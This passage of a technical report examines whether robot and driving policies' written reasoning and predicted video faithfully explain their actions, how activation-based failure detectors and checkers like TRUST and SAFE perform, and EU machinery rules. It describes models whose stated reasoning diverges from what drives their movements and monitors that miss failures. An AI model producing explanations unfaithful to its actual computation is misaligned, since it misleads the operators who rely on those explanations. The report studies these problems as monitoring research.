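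The two results can be reconciled if the policy uses the reasoning mostly as a second copy of the instruction. In earlier tests by Trinh and colleagues, wrong object names in the reasoning lowered scores by 19 points on LIBERO-Goal but only 3 to 6 on the other suites, where the scene gives more information about the task. The average drop over the four suites is about 8 points, which is hard to detect with 100 episodes. Karnik and colleagues note that an earlier analysis found the policy sensitive to object names but not to spatial terms or the order of the steps. On this evidence, an operator can use the text to check which object the robot is likely to pursue, but can't rely on it to predict how the robot will move or when it will let go.

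Models differ in how much they follow the instruction and how much they follow the reasoning. In a test that Trinh and colleagues summarise, researchers gave the policy GraspVLA one instruction together with the reasoning for a different one. It completed the task in the reasoning in 94 per cent of trials and never completed the task in the instruction.

### Training with reasoning, acting without it

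Training a policy on written reasoning can change its weights in useful ways even if the policy writes nothing when it runs. *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026) concludes that reasoning helps when it shapes the policy's internal representations, and that making the policy write more text doesn't help by itself. Its model, ERVLA, is trained with reasoning dropout, which leaves the reasoning out of some training examples so that the policy also learns to act without it.

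DeepThinkVLA succeeded in 91 of 100 episodes with no text, so a policy trained to reason can act without reasoning. Karnik and colleagues had no matching policy trained without reasoning, so they couldn't test whether the training helped. The policy may also still be influenced by text when it has some. For instance, Alpamayo-1.5 follows almost the same path without its reasoning, yet a false sentence can change that path.

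Reinforcement learning can also improve a policy's actions without improving its text. Foutter and colleagues had an annotator compare the text of two Alpamayo versions, before and after reinforcement learning, on 200 samples. The later version often predicted better paths even when its text was no better or had got worse.

The evidence is mixed on whether predicting video at run time improves a robot's performance. *Fast-WAM* (2026), which trains on video but doesn't generate it at run time, performs competitively in simulation and on real tasks. Its delay is 190 milliseconds, less than a quarter of the delay of models that generate the video first. However, *GlanceWAM* (2026) reports a 7.8 per cent gain on simulated kitchen tasks from predicting future images at run time.

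Run-time prediction may be more useful when the scene is unfamiliar. *What Matters in Designing World Action Models* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of policies that differed only in whether the action tokens could use the predicted future. Access to the prediction raised success by about 15 per cent on the altered scenes of LIBERO-Plus, but lowered it by 2 to 4 per cent on familiar tasks. *What Makes World Action Models Generalize?* (2026) mentions that another project, Faster-WAM, also finds run-time prediction important when the environment changes.

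### Testing the predicted video

Few researchers have edited a predicted video to see whether the robot follows the change. Tang and colleagues come closest. They edited the internal representation of two future moments while the policy was generating its actions, and left the current image unchanged. One test mixed the predictions with up to 50 per cent noise, and the other swapped the order of the two moments.

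The noise changed the actions by less than 1 per cent and had no substantial effect on success. Swapping the order changed the actions by 2 per cent on familiar tasks and 13 to 14 per cent on altered ones. It lowered success by 6 to 11 per cent on familiar tasks and 24 to 32 per cent on altered ones. The prediction therefore influences the movement, mainly through the order of events.

This is weak evidence for video as an explanation, since an operator would mostly watch to see which object is affected and what happens to it. Predictions with 50 per cent noise may still contain that information, so the test doesn't show that the policy ignores it. A better test would replace a prediction of the arm taking the soup with an equally realistic one of it taking the milk, then check which item the arm takes.

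There is more evidence on whether predicted video is accurate. *GreenWAM* (2026) compared predicted frames with the robot's camera images after each chunk. In successful episodes in familiar scenes, the predictions beat repeating the last frame by a median of 9.6 decibels, meaning their squared pixel error was about one-ninth as large. In one failure, the model correctly predicted that the blocks would end up in the wrong order, so an observer who knew the goal could have intervened. In another, in a randomised scene, the predicted scene differed from the real one and would have been a poor warning.

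An accurate prediction can help catch failures even if it did not produce the action. The verifier in *When to Trust Imagination* (2026) compares the predicted future with the actual camera images as the robot moves, and has the policy replan if they no longer match. *Future Anchored Verification and Online Recovery for World Action Models* (2026) also keeps the prediction for checking, whereas most world action models stop using it after producing the actions. *Test-Time Scaling for World Action Models via Zero-Shot Geometric Evaluation* (2026) uses predicted futures before the robot acts, to choose among candidate actions.

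### Benefits and costs

A written plan can reveal a mistake before the robot makes it. A person could review the plan for a ten-minute task, but not a new passage for every chunk of actions, so frequent checks have to be automatic. The verdicts of TRUST, an automatic checker, matched those of its AI judge on 88.9 per cent of Alpamayo-1.5's sentences. When a second AI model judged sentences from 100 scenes, TRUST detected only 71 per cent of those that model judged incorrect.

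People have successfully corrected the written reasoning of at least one robot arm. Trinh and colleagues report that, in the original work on embodied chain of thought, rewriting the reasoning once per attempt in response to human feedback raised success on the hardest tasks from 32 to 80 per cent. Like the coaching of π0.7, this needs a person present, and it works only if the policy acts on the rewritten text.

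The text can also serve as a record for investigators to read after an accident, but reading it would not establish why the car turned. If the operator had also stored the images and the random starting noise, investigators could rerun the model with different text to find out whether the turn depended on the text.

The main drawback at run time is delay, because the policy has to generate the text before the movement. Automatic correction adds further delay. With TRUST, Alpamayo-1.5 took 2.27 seconds per decision on a data-centre graphics card, about 81 per cent longer than without it. The extra time is roughly one second, in which a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels 14 metres. DeepThinkVLA took 4.4 seconds with TRUST for each chunk of ten actions.

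Reasoning also needs annotation that ordinary demonstrations lack. Other models can write most of it, but they make mistakes about causes. When Chembu and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 to chart which objects affected a car's behaviour, human reviewers had to edit 46 per cent of the 3,189 valid charts. TRUST needed about 49,000 labelled pieces of reasoning for driving and 47,000 for the robot arm.

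Developers can train for better explanations, but this may make unfaithful ones harder to spot. Foutter and colleagues rewarded a driving model for text that fitted the scene, followed logically from step to step and matched its path. In artificial test scenes with rare events, the model responded to changes 1.6 times as much as a leading existing model. They acknowledge that a model can still produce perfectly consistent text while computing its path some other way.

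Even a test that seems to confirm the explanation can mislead. Manalu and colleagues erased the object named in the reasoning from the camera images and ran AutoVLA and the two Alpamayo models again. The new text never treated the erased object as present, so someone reading only the text would have concluded that the models were responding correctly. But in some cases, the text changed from "nudge right" to "nudge left" while the path stayed almost the same. They do not report how often this happened.

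## Relying on a robot whose reasoning cannot be inspected

An operator who can't read a policy's activations or count on its written reasons still has to decide whether to let the robot work near people. One argument is that nobody should use such a robot until somebody can inspect how it chooses its movements, because a wrong movement can do harm before anyone intervenes. On this view, tests will miss some dangerous faults because they can't cover every situation, and inspecting the model would reveal those faults.

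The conclusion follows only if inspection finds what tests miss and nothing else would prevent the harm. Both conditions are doubtful for a fenced arm that presses bearings into housings, but less doubtful for a robot that tidies a kitchen.

### Limits on force, speed and distance

A robot can do harm before anyone reacts. If the hand of a Franka arm running π0 moves at one metre a second, it travels 80 cm before the next chunk of actions begins, and few people could notice an error and press a stop button in that time.

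How much harm follows depends on whether the arm hits anyone and how hard, and an engineer can control both without understanding the policy. If the moving part of the arm behaves like a mass of 10 kg, its kinetic energy (½mv²) is 5 joules at one metre a second and 0.3 joules at a quarter of that speed. A scanner can also stop the arm when a person comes too close. The distance at which it has to act is roughly

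d = v_p (t_r + t_s) + v_r t_r + ½ v_r t_s

where v_p is the person's walking speed, v_r is the arm's speed, t_r is the time the system takes to react and t_s is the time the arm takes to stop. For a person walking at 1.6 metres a second, an arm moving at 1 metre a second, a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and a stopping time of 0.3 seconds, d is 0.64 + 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.89 metres. A real installation would need a further margin for errors in measurement.

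This calculation does not depend on why the policy moved the arm. A separate safety controller can enforce the limits whether the policy located the right part, replayed a memorized path or responded to a shadow. Industrial robot safety already works largely this way. ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, has one part for the robot and another for the complete installation. The 2025 edition added guidance on contact between robots and people that ISO had previously published separately.

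The case for relying on a policy that cannot be inspected is stronger when the task is narrow. If a fixture holds every housing in the same place, a fence keeps people out, and the policy has passed its 299 test attempts, a manufacturer has good reason to consider the arm safe, even without having identified any features in the policy's activations. But the manufacturer has to add the limits, since Black and colleagues ran π0.5 without collision detection.

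### A gentle movement with the wrong object

A laboratory arm that obeys every physical limit, moving slowly, touching nobody and staying inside its permitted area, may still poison a technician by handing over the wrong vial. Fine-tuned policies are prone to this kind of mistake. In simulation, π0.5 usually reached for the wrong object after two objects had swapped places, and a force limit would not have prevented those reaches.

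Whether a limit is safe also depends on what the gripper is holding. A force that is harmless from a blunt gripper can cause a serious cut if it is holding a knife. Stopping isn't always safe either, for instance when the arm is holding a pan of hot oil or holding tissue aside during surgery.

Another simple device can catch some of these errors. A barcode reader can check the vial before the arm hands it over, and a scale can check how much liquid the arm has poured. Such checks need a list of acceptable results, which a pharmacy has and a household usually doesn't. Household objects such as mugs usually have no barcodes, and "clear the table" doesn't specify which papers are rubbish. The case for inspecting the policy is therefore strongest when the task is open-ended and a mistake is hard to undo, even if the arm is weak.

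### Which faults do tests miss?

A team can't test a robot in every combination of conditions. With 20 objects, 30 positions, 10 kinds of lighting and 50 instructions, there are 300,000 combinations, and at two minutes per attempt a robot would need 10,000 hours to try each one once. A random sample from the robot's real work is enough to estimate the average failure rate, but a low average doesn't rule out frequent failures in a rare and dangerous situation. If a situation comes up once in 1,000 attempts, it has only about a 26 per cent chance of appearing in a test of 299 attempts. A policy that always fails in that situation could still meet a standard of less than 1 per cent failures overall.

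Other faults go unnoticed because the test is poorly chosen. *LangForce* (2026) compares a normal VLA with a policy that receives no instructions. On three LIBERO suites, the policy without instructions succeeded in 90.2, 99.6 and 86.0 per cent of rollouts, close to the normal model's 97.8, 98.8 and 92.0. On LIBERO-Goal, where one scene allows ten tasks, it succeeded in 9.8 per cent, compared with 97.4 for the normal model. A team that tested only on the first three suites could have approved a robot that can't take instructions, though testing in scenes that allow several tasks would have been enough to reveal the fault. The problem may extend beyond LIBERO, since the policy without instructions also reached a training loss similar to the normal model's on two large collections of real robot recordings.

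Inspection can still suggest which tests to run. For example, Wulff and Cangelosi found a weak response to instructions naming an absent object, which is a reason to ask the arm for something that isn't there and watch what it picks up instead. This test is easy to run, but a team might not think of it if its demonstrations always contain the named object.

### Masking parts of the image

The best evidence that inspecting a policy can indicate how it will do on unfamiliar tasks comes from the image-masking method in *Embodied Interpretability*. The method blurs random parts of the camera image, recomputes π0.5's action and records the squared change. It repeats this with 100 random masks, then scores each region by the average change across the runs that blurred it. If 50 runs blur a tin and their squared changes add up to 1.0, the tin scores 0.02. Each run also blurs other regions, so the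 method needs many runs to separate their effects.

It then takes the highest-scoring regions, up to 10 per cent of the total score, and calculates what share of them is irrelevant to the task, such as a wall, a reflection or an object the robot doesn't need. If 5 of the 20 regions show the wall, the share is 25 per cent.

The researchers fine-tuned π0.5 on 18 simulated tasks and tested it on those and 23 new ones, with 25 attempts at each task for each of five random seeds. The more a policy relied on irrelevant regions in a task, the less often it succeeded. The correlation was strong, at −0.77, which is equivalent to about 59 per cent of the variance in success. However, the researchers calculated five correlations with different cut-offs, and this was the largest. The calculation also combined the training tasks with the new ones. A policy may succeed more often and rely less on irrelevant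 regions in tasks it was trained on, so the reliance score may partly measure familiarity. A correlation within the new tasks alone would be better evidence that a team can use the score to predict which new tasks a policy will fail.

One score takes 5.18 seconds, about 65 times as long as computing an ordinary action, so the method is too slow to stop a moving arm. But it is cheap to use for checks before deployment. Scoring 1,000 recorded moments would take about 86 minutes and cost just over $4 at the $3 an hour assumed for the bearing example, compared with $598 for the final test in that example. The team would also need to mark the irrelevant regions. A simulator can do this exactly, but real photographs require a separate image-segmentation model.

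The results could help a team decide what to change. In one example of closing a jar, 2 to 15 per cent of the most influential regions in the wrist camera's image were irrelevant, depending on how the researchers disturbed the scene, compared with 24 to 56 per cent for the front camera. A team with that result might record demonstrations against more varied backgrounds. But a low score wouldn't show that the policy is safe. A policy can depend on the right tin in its usual place and still fail to find it elsewhere. The score can also mislead when two movements are equally good, such as passing an obstacle on either side. The researchers warn against treating it as a formal guarantee.

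### Predicting failures from activations

A detector that runs alongside the policy could help with faults that nobody found beforehand. *SAFE* (2025) trains a small network to estimate from the policy's last layer whether an attempt is failing. The training data consists of complete rollouts marked only as successes or failures, so nobody has to mark when each failure began. In the simpler of its two versions, the detector adds up a score over time:

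s_t = σ(g(e₁)) + σ(g(e₂)) + … + σ(g(e_t))

Here e is the policy's vector of activations when it computes a chunk, g is the small network, and σ converts the network's output to a number between 0 and 1. Suppose each chunk adds 0.1 to the score while the task is going well and 0.8 after the robot drops a pot. After ten normal chunks the score is 1.0, and two chunks after the drop it is 2.6. If the threshold at that point is 2.5, the alarm goes off.

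The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses the scores of earlier successful attempts to set a limit that new successes will rarely exceed. A team can choose a false-alarm rate of, say, 10 per cent. The guarantee of that rate assumes that new attempts resemble the earlier ones, so it doesn't strictly apply to a new task.

The table shows how well the simpler version separated failures from successes in simulation. Each figure is the percentage chance that a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen success, so guessing would give 50.

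| Policy and simulator | Tasks used to train the detector | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Long | 72.7 | 73.5 |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO-Long | 90.1 | 80.4 |
| π0, LIBERO-Long | 73.5 | 73.3 |
| π0, SimplerEnv | 89.5 | 84.8 |
| Average | 81.4 | 78.0 |

The activations contain information about failure that carries over to new tasks. The probabilities that OpenVLA and π0-FAST assign to their own action tokens were much less useful for detecting failure, averaging at best 62 per cent on new tasks. Comparing the activations with those from earlier successes and failures reached 74 per cent, so the trained detector adds only about four points.

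The researchers also tested the detector on a physical Franka arm running π0-FAST, with 30 successful and 30 failed attempts at each of 13 tasks. The simpler version performed better than any other method they tried on the arm. It adds less than a millisecond to each computation, but the alarm may still come too late. The paper illustrates two failures on the physical arm. In one, the alarm came after the policy had frozen, and in the other, it came after an object had slipped from the gripper. An alarm that late can still protect the rest of a production run, but it can't prevent damage to an object that has already been dropped. In simulation, the detector flagged some failures early in the attempt, possibly before the point where a person judged that the robot had failed.

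Yang and Mokalla used signals that are easier to interpret. They found that the confidence of their movement-direction classifier helps predict failure, as does the way π0.5 distributes its attention over the image. Classifiers for the state of the gripper were less useful. They also trained a classifier on random labels for comparison, and found that meaningful direction labels were important to the confidence signal. But their measures summarise whole episodes, so they don't show how early a warning could come.

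An operator who knows that a robot's attempt is failing may not know why. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) describes a method that also tries to identify the type of failure when it detects one. On a physical robot, it identified the right type 54 to 57 per cent of the time in conditions like those in its training data, depending on how the researchers labelled the failures. In unfamiliar conditions it was right 13 to 22 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. An operator could therefore use its diagnosis for familiar work, but not in unfamiliar conditions, where help is most needed.

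Other recent work tries to make the warnings earlier or easier to interpret. *ReAP* (2026) aims to predict the risk of the robot's planned action instead of recognising a failure in the images. *VLAConf* (2026) measures how closely the activations resemble those from successful demonstrations, then uses the outcomes of past attempts to convert this similarity into a probability of success.

### When failures are rare

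Even a good detector will be wrong in most of its alarms if the policy seldom fails. Suppose a policy fails in 1 per cent of attempts, and a detector catches 90 per cent of failures but also raises an alarm in 10 per cent of successes. In 10,000 attempts there are 100 failures and 9,900 successes. The detector catches 90 of the failures and raises 990 false alarms, so the share of its alarms that are right is

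90 / (90 + 990) = 8.3 per cent

The same detector looks far better in an experiment where half the attempts are failures, as in the tests on the physical Franka arm.

| Attempts that fail | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 90% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 1% | 8.3% |
| 0.1% | 0.9% |

A detector whose alarms are mostly false can still be useful. In the example, only 10 of the 8,920 attempts without an alarm fail, or about 0.1 per cent. If somebody can always step in before harm occurs, the detector allows them to prevent harm from nine in ten failures. But somebody has to respond to 1,080 alarms, about one for every nine attempts. If each takes a minute, that is 18 hours of work for 10,000 attempts, which may be reasonable for an arm handling expensive glassware but not for one packing socks. The larger danger is that an operator who finds eleven false alarms for every real one will stop checking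 them. For half the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 10 per cent to about 0.9 per cent.

### What European law requires

The European Union's main law for AI in machines will be *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, which replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. Under the original AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, a robot with a high-risk AI system would also have had to meet that Act's technical requirements directly. The EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, exempts machinery from meeting those requirements directly. The European Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

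These requirements have to reflect the AI Act's rules on risk management, training data, technical documentation, logging, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. They also have to cover quality management, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. A manufacturer can document its demonstrations, test the policy, record the robot's actions and give an operator a stop button without being able to explain any of the policy's activations.

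Two provisions come closer to requiring an explanation. The AI Act requires that users of a high-risk system be able to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The Machinery Regulation's annex on health and safety requires, where relevant, that autonomous machines with "self-evolving" behaviour communicate to operators, in an understandable way, what they are going to do and why. A manufacturer could try to meet this requirement by having the robot write out a subtask, but that text may not reflect what produced the movement. Neither provision clearly requires the manufacturer to trace a movement through the network. It is also uncertain whether a policy whose weights stay fixed during operation counts as self-evolving.

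Whether the high-risk rules apply depends largely on whether the AI has a safety function. The European Union's Omnibus describes this as an intended purpose of preventing or reducing risks to people or property, and excludes systems meant only for automation, convenience or better performance. EUROGIP, an organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe, lists a vision system that detects people and an autonomous anti-collision device among its examples of AI that affects safety in its summary *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). The classification isn't obvious for a policy that only sorts vials, when a wrong vial could poison someone. The policy might fall outside the high-risk rules because it only automates a task, but the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* describes the exemption as applying only when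 a failure wouldn't endanger health or safety.

According to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, the strictest procedure, assessment by an independent body, applies to safety components that use machine learning, show fully or partially self-evolving behaviour and ensure a safety function. A manufacturer therefore has a reason to keep the learned policy separate from the safety controller, and to build the controller from conventional parts that an assessor can check.

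Critics think the change weakens protection for workers. Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* objects that AI used to protect people is no longer directly covered by rules written specifically for AI. EUROGIP says the aim is to reorganise the obligations rather than remove them, but that the result will depend on what the Commission writes. From January 2027, the Machinery Regulation's general safety requirements will cover robots even if the Commission's requirements do not yet apply.

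### After the customer fine-tunes the policy

When a customer fine-tunes a policy, it is no longer the one the manufacturer tested. The earlier 299 successes no longer support the claim that the fine-tuned policy fails in less than 1 per cent of attempts, even on a task the customer didn't mean to change. A small change in the weights isn't enough reassurance, because steering a single feature could easily ruin π0.5's performance.

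Evidence about the physical limits can remain valid after fine-tuning, because the speed limit, the force limit and the scanner don't depend on the weights. But the customer must also keep the same gripper, kinds of objects and layout. Fine-tuning an arm to carry knives instead of sponges would require a new risk assessment even if the policy never made a mistake.

A customer who modifies a robot may also take on responsibility for it, because the European Union's Machinery Regulation generally gives the manufacturer's duties to whoever makes a "substantial modification" to a machine. A digital change counts only if the manufacturer didn't foresee or plan it and it creates a new hazard or increases a risk. The change must also require either new guards or protective devices that affect the existing safety control system, or further measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

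Fine-tuning will often not count under this definition. A manufacturer that sells a robot with fine-tuning software has presumably foreseen that customers will use it. And if a customer's new policy picks up the wrong vials, the remedy is a barcode reader or better training data, not a stronger fence. The customer could therefore make the robot more dangerous without legally becoming its manufacturer, although other rules on workplace safety and liability may still apply. The manufacturer would have tested a policy that the robot no longer runs. A sensible contract would state which tasks the customer may add, which tests must follow and who keeps copies of the weights, the demonstrations and the normalisation statistics.

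Fine-tuning can also make the failure detector less reliable, because it changes the activations the detector uses. A customer would at least have to test the detector on the new policy, and might have to retrain it. Collecting 30 natural failures of a task, as many as the SAFE experiment used, would take about 3,000 attempts if the policy fails once in a hundred. At $2 an attempt, that is $6,000, about four times what the bearing task cost to set up. A team could provoke failures more cheaply by moving parts or dimming the lights, but a detector trained on those might miss the failures that happen in ordinary work.
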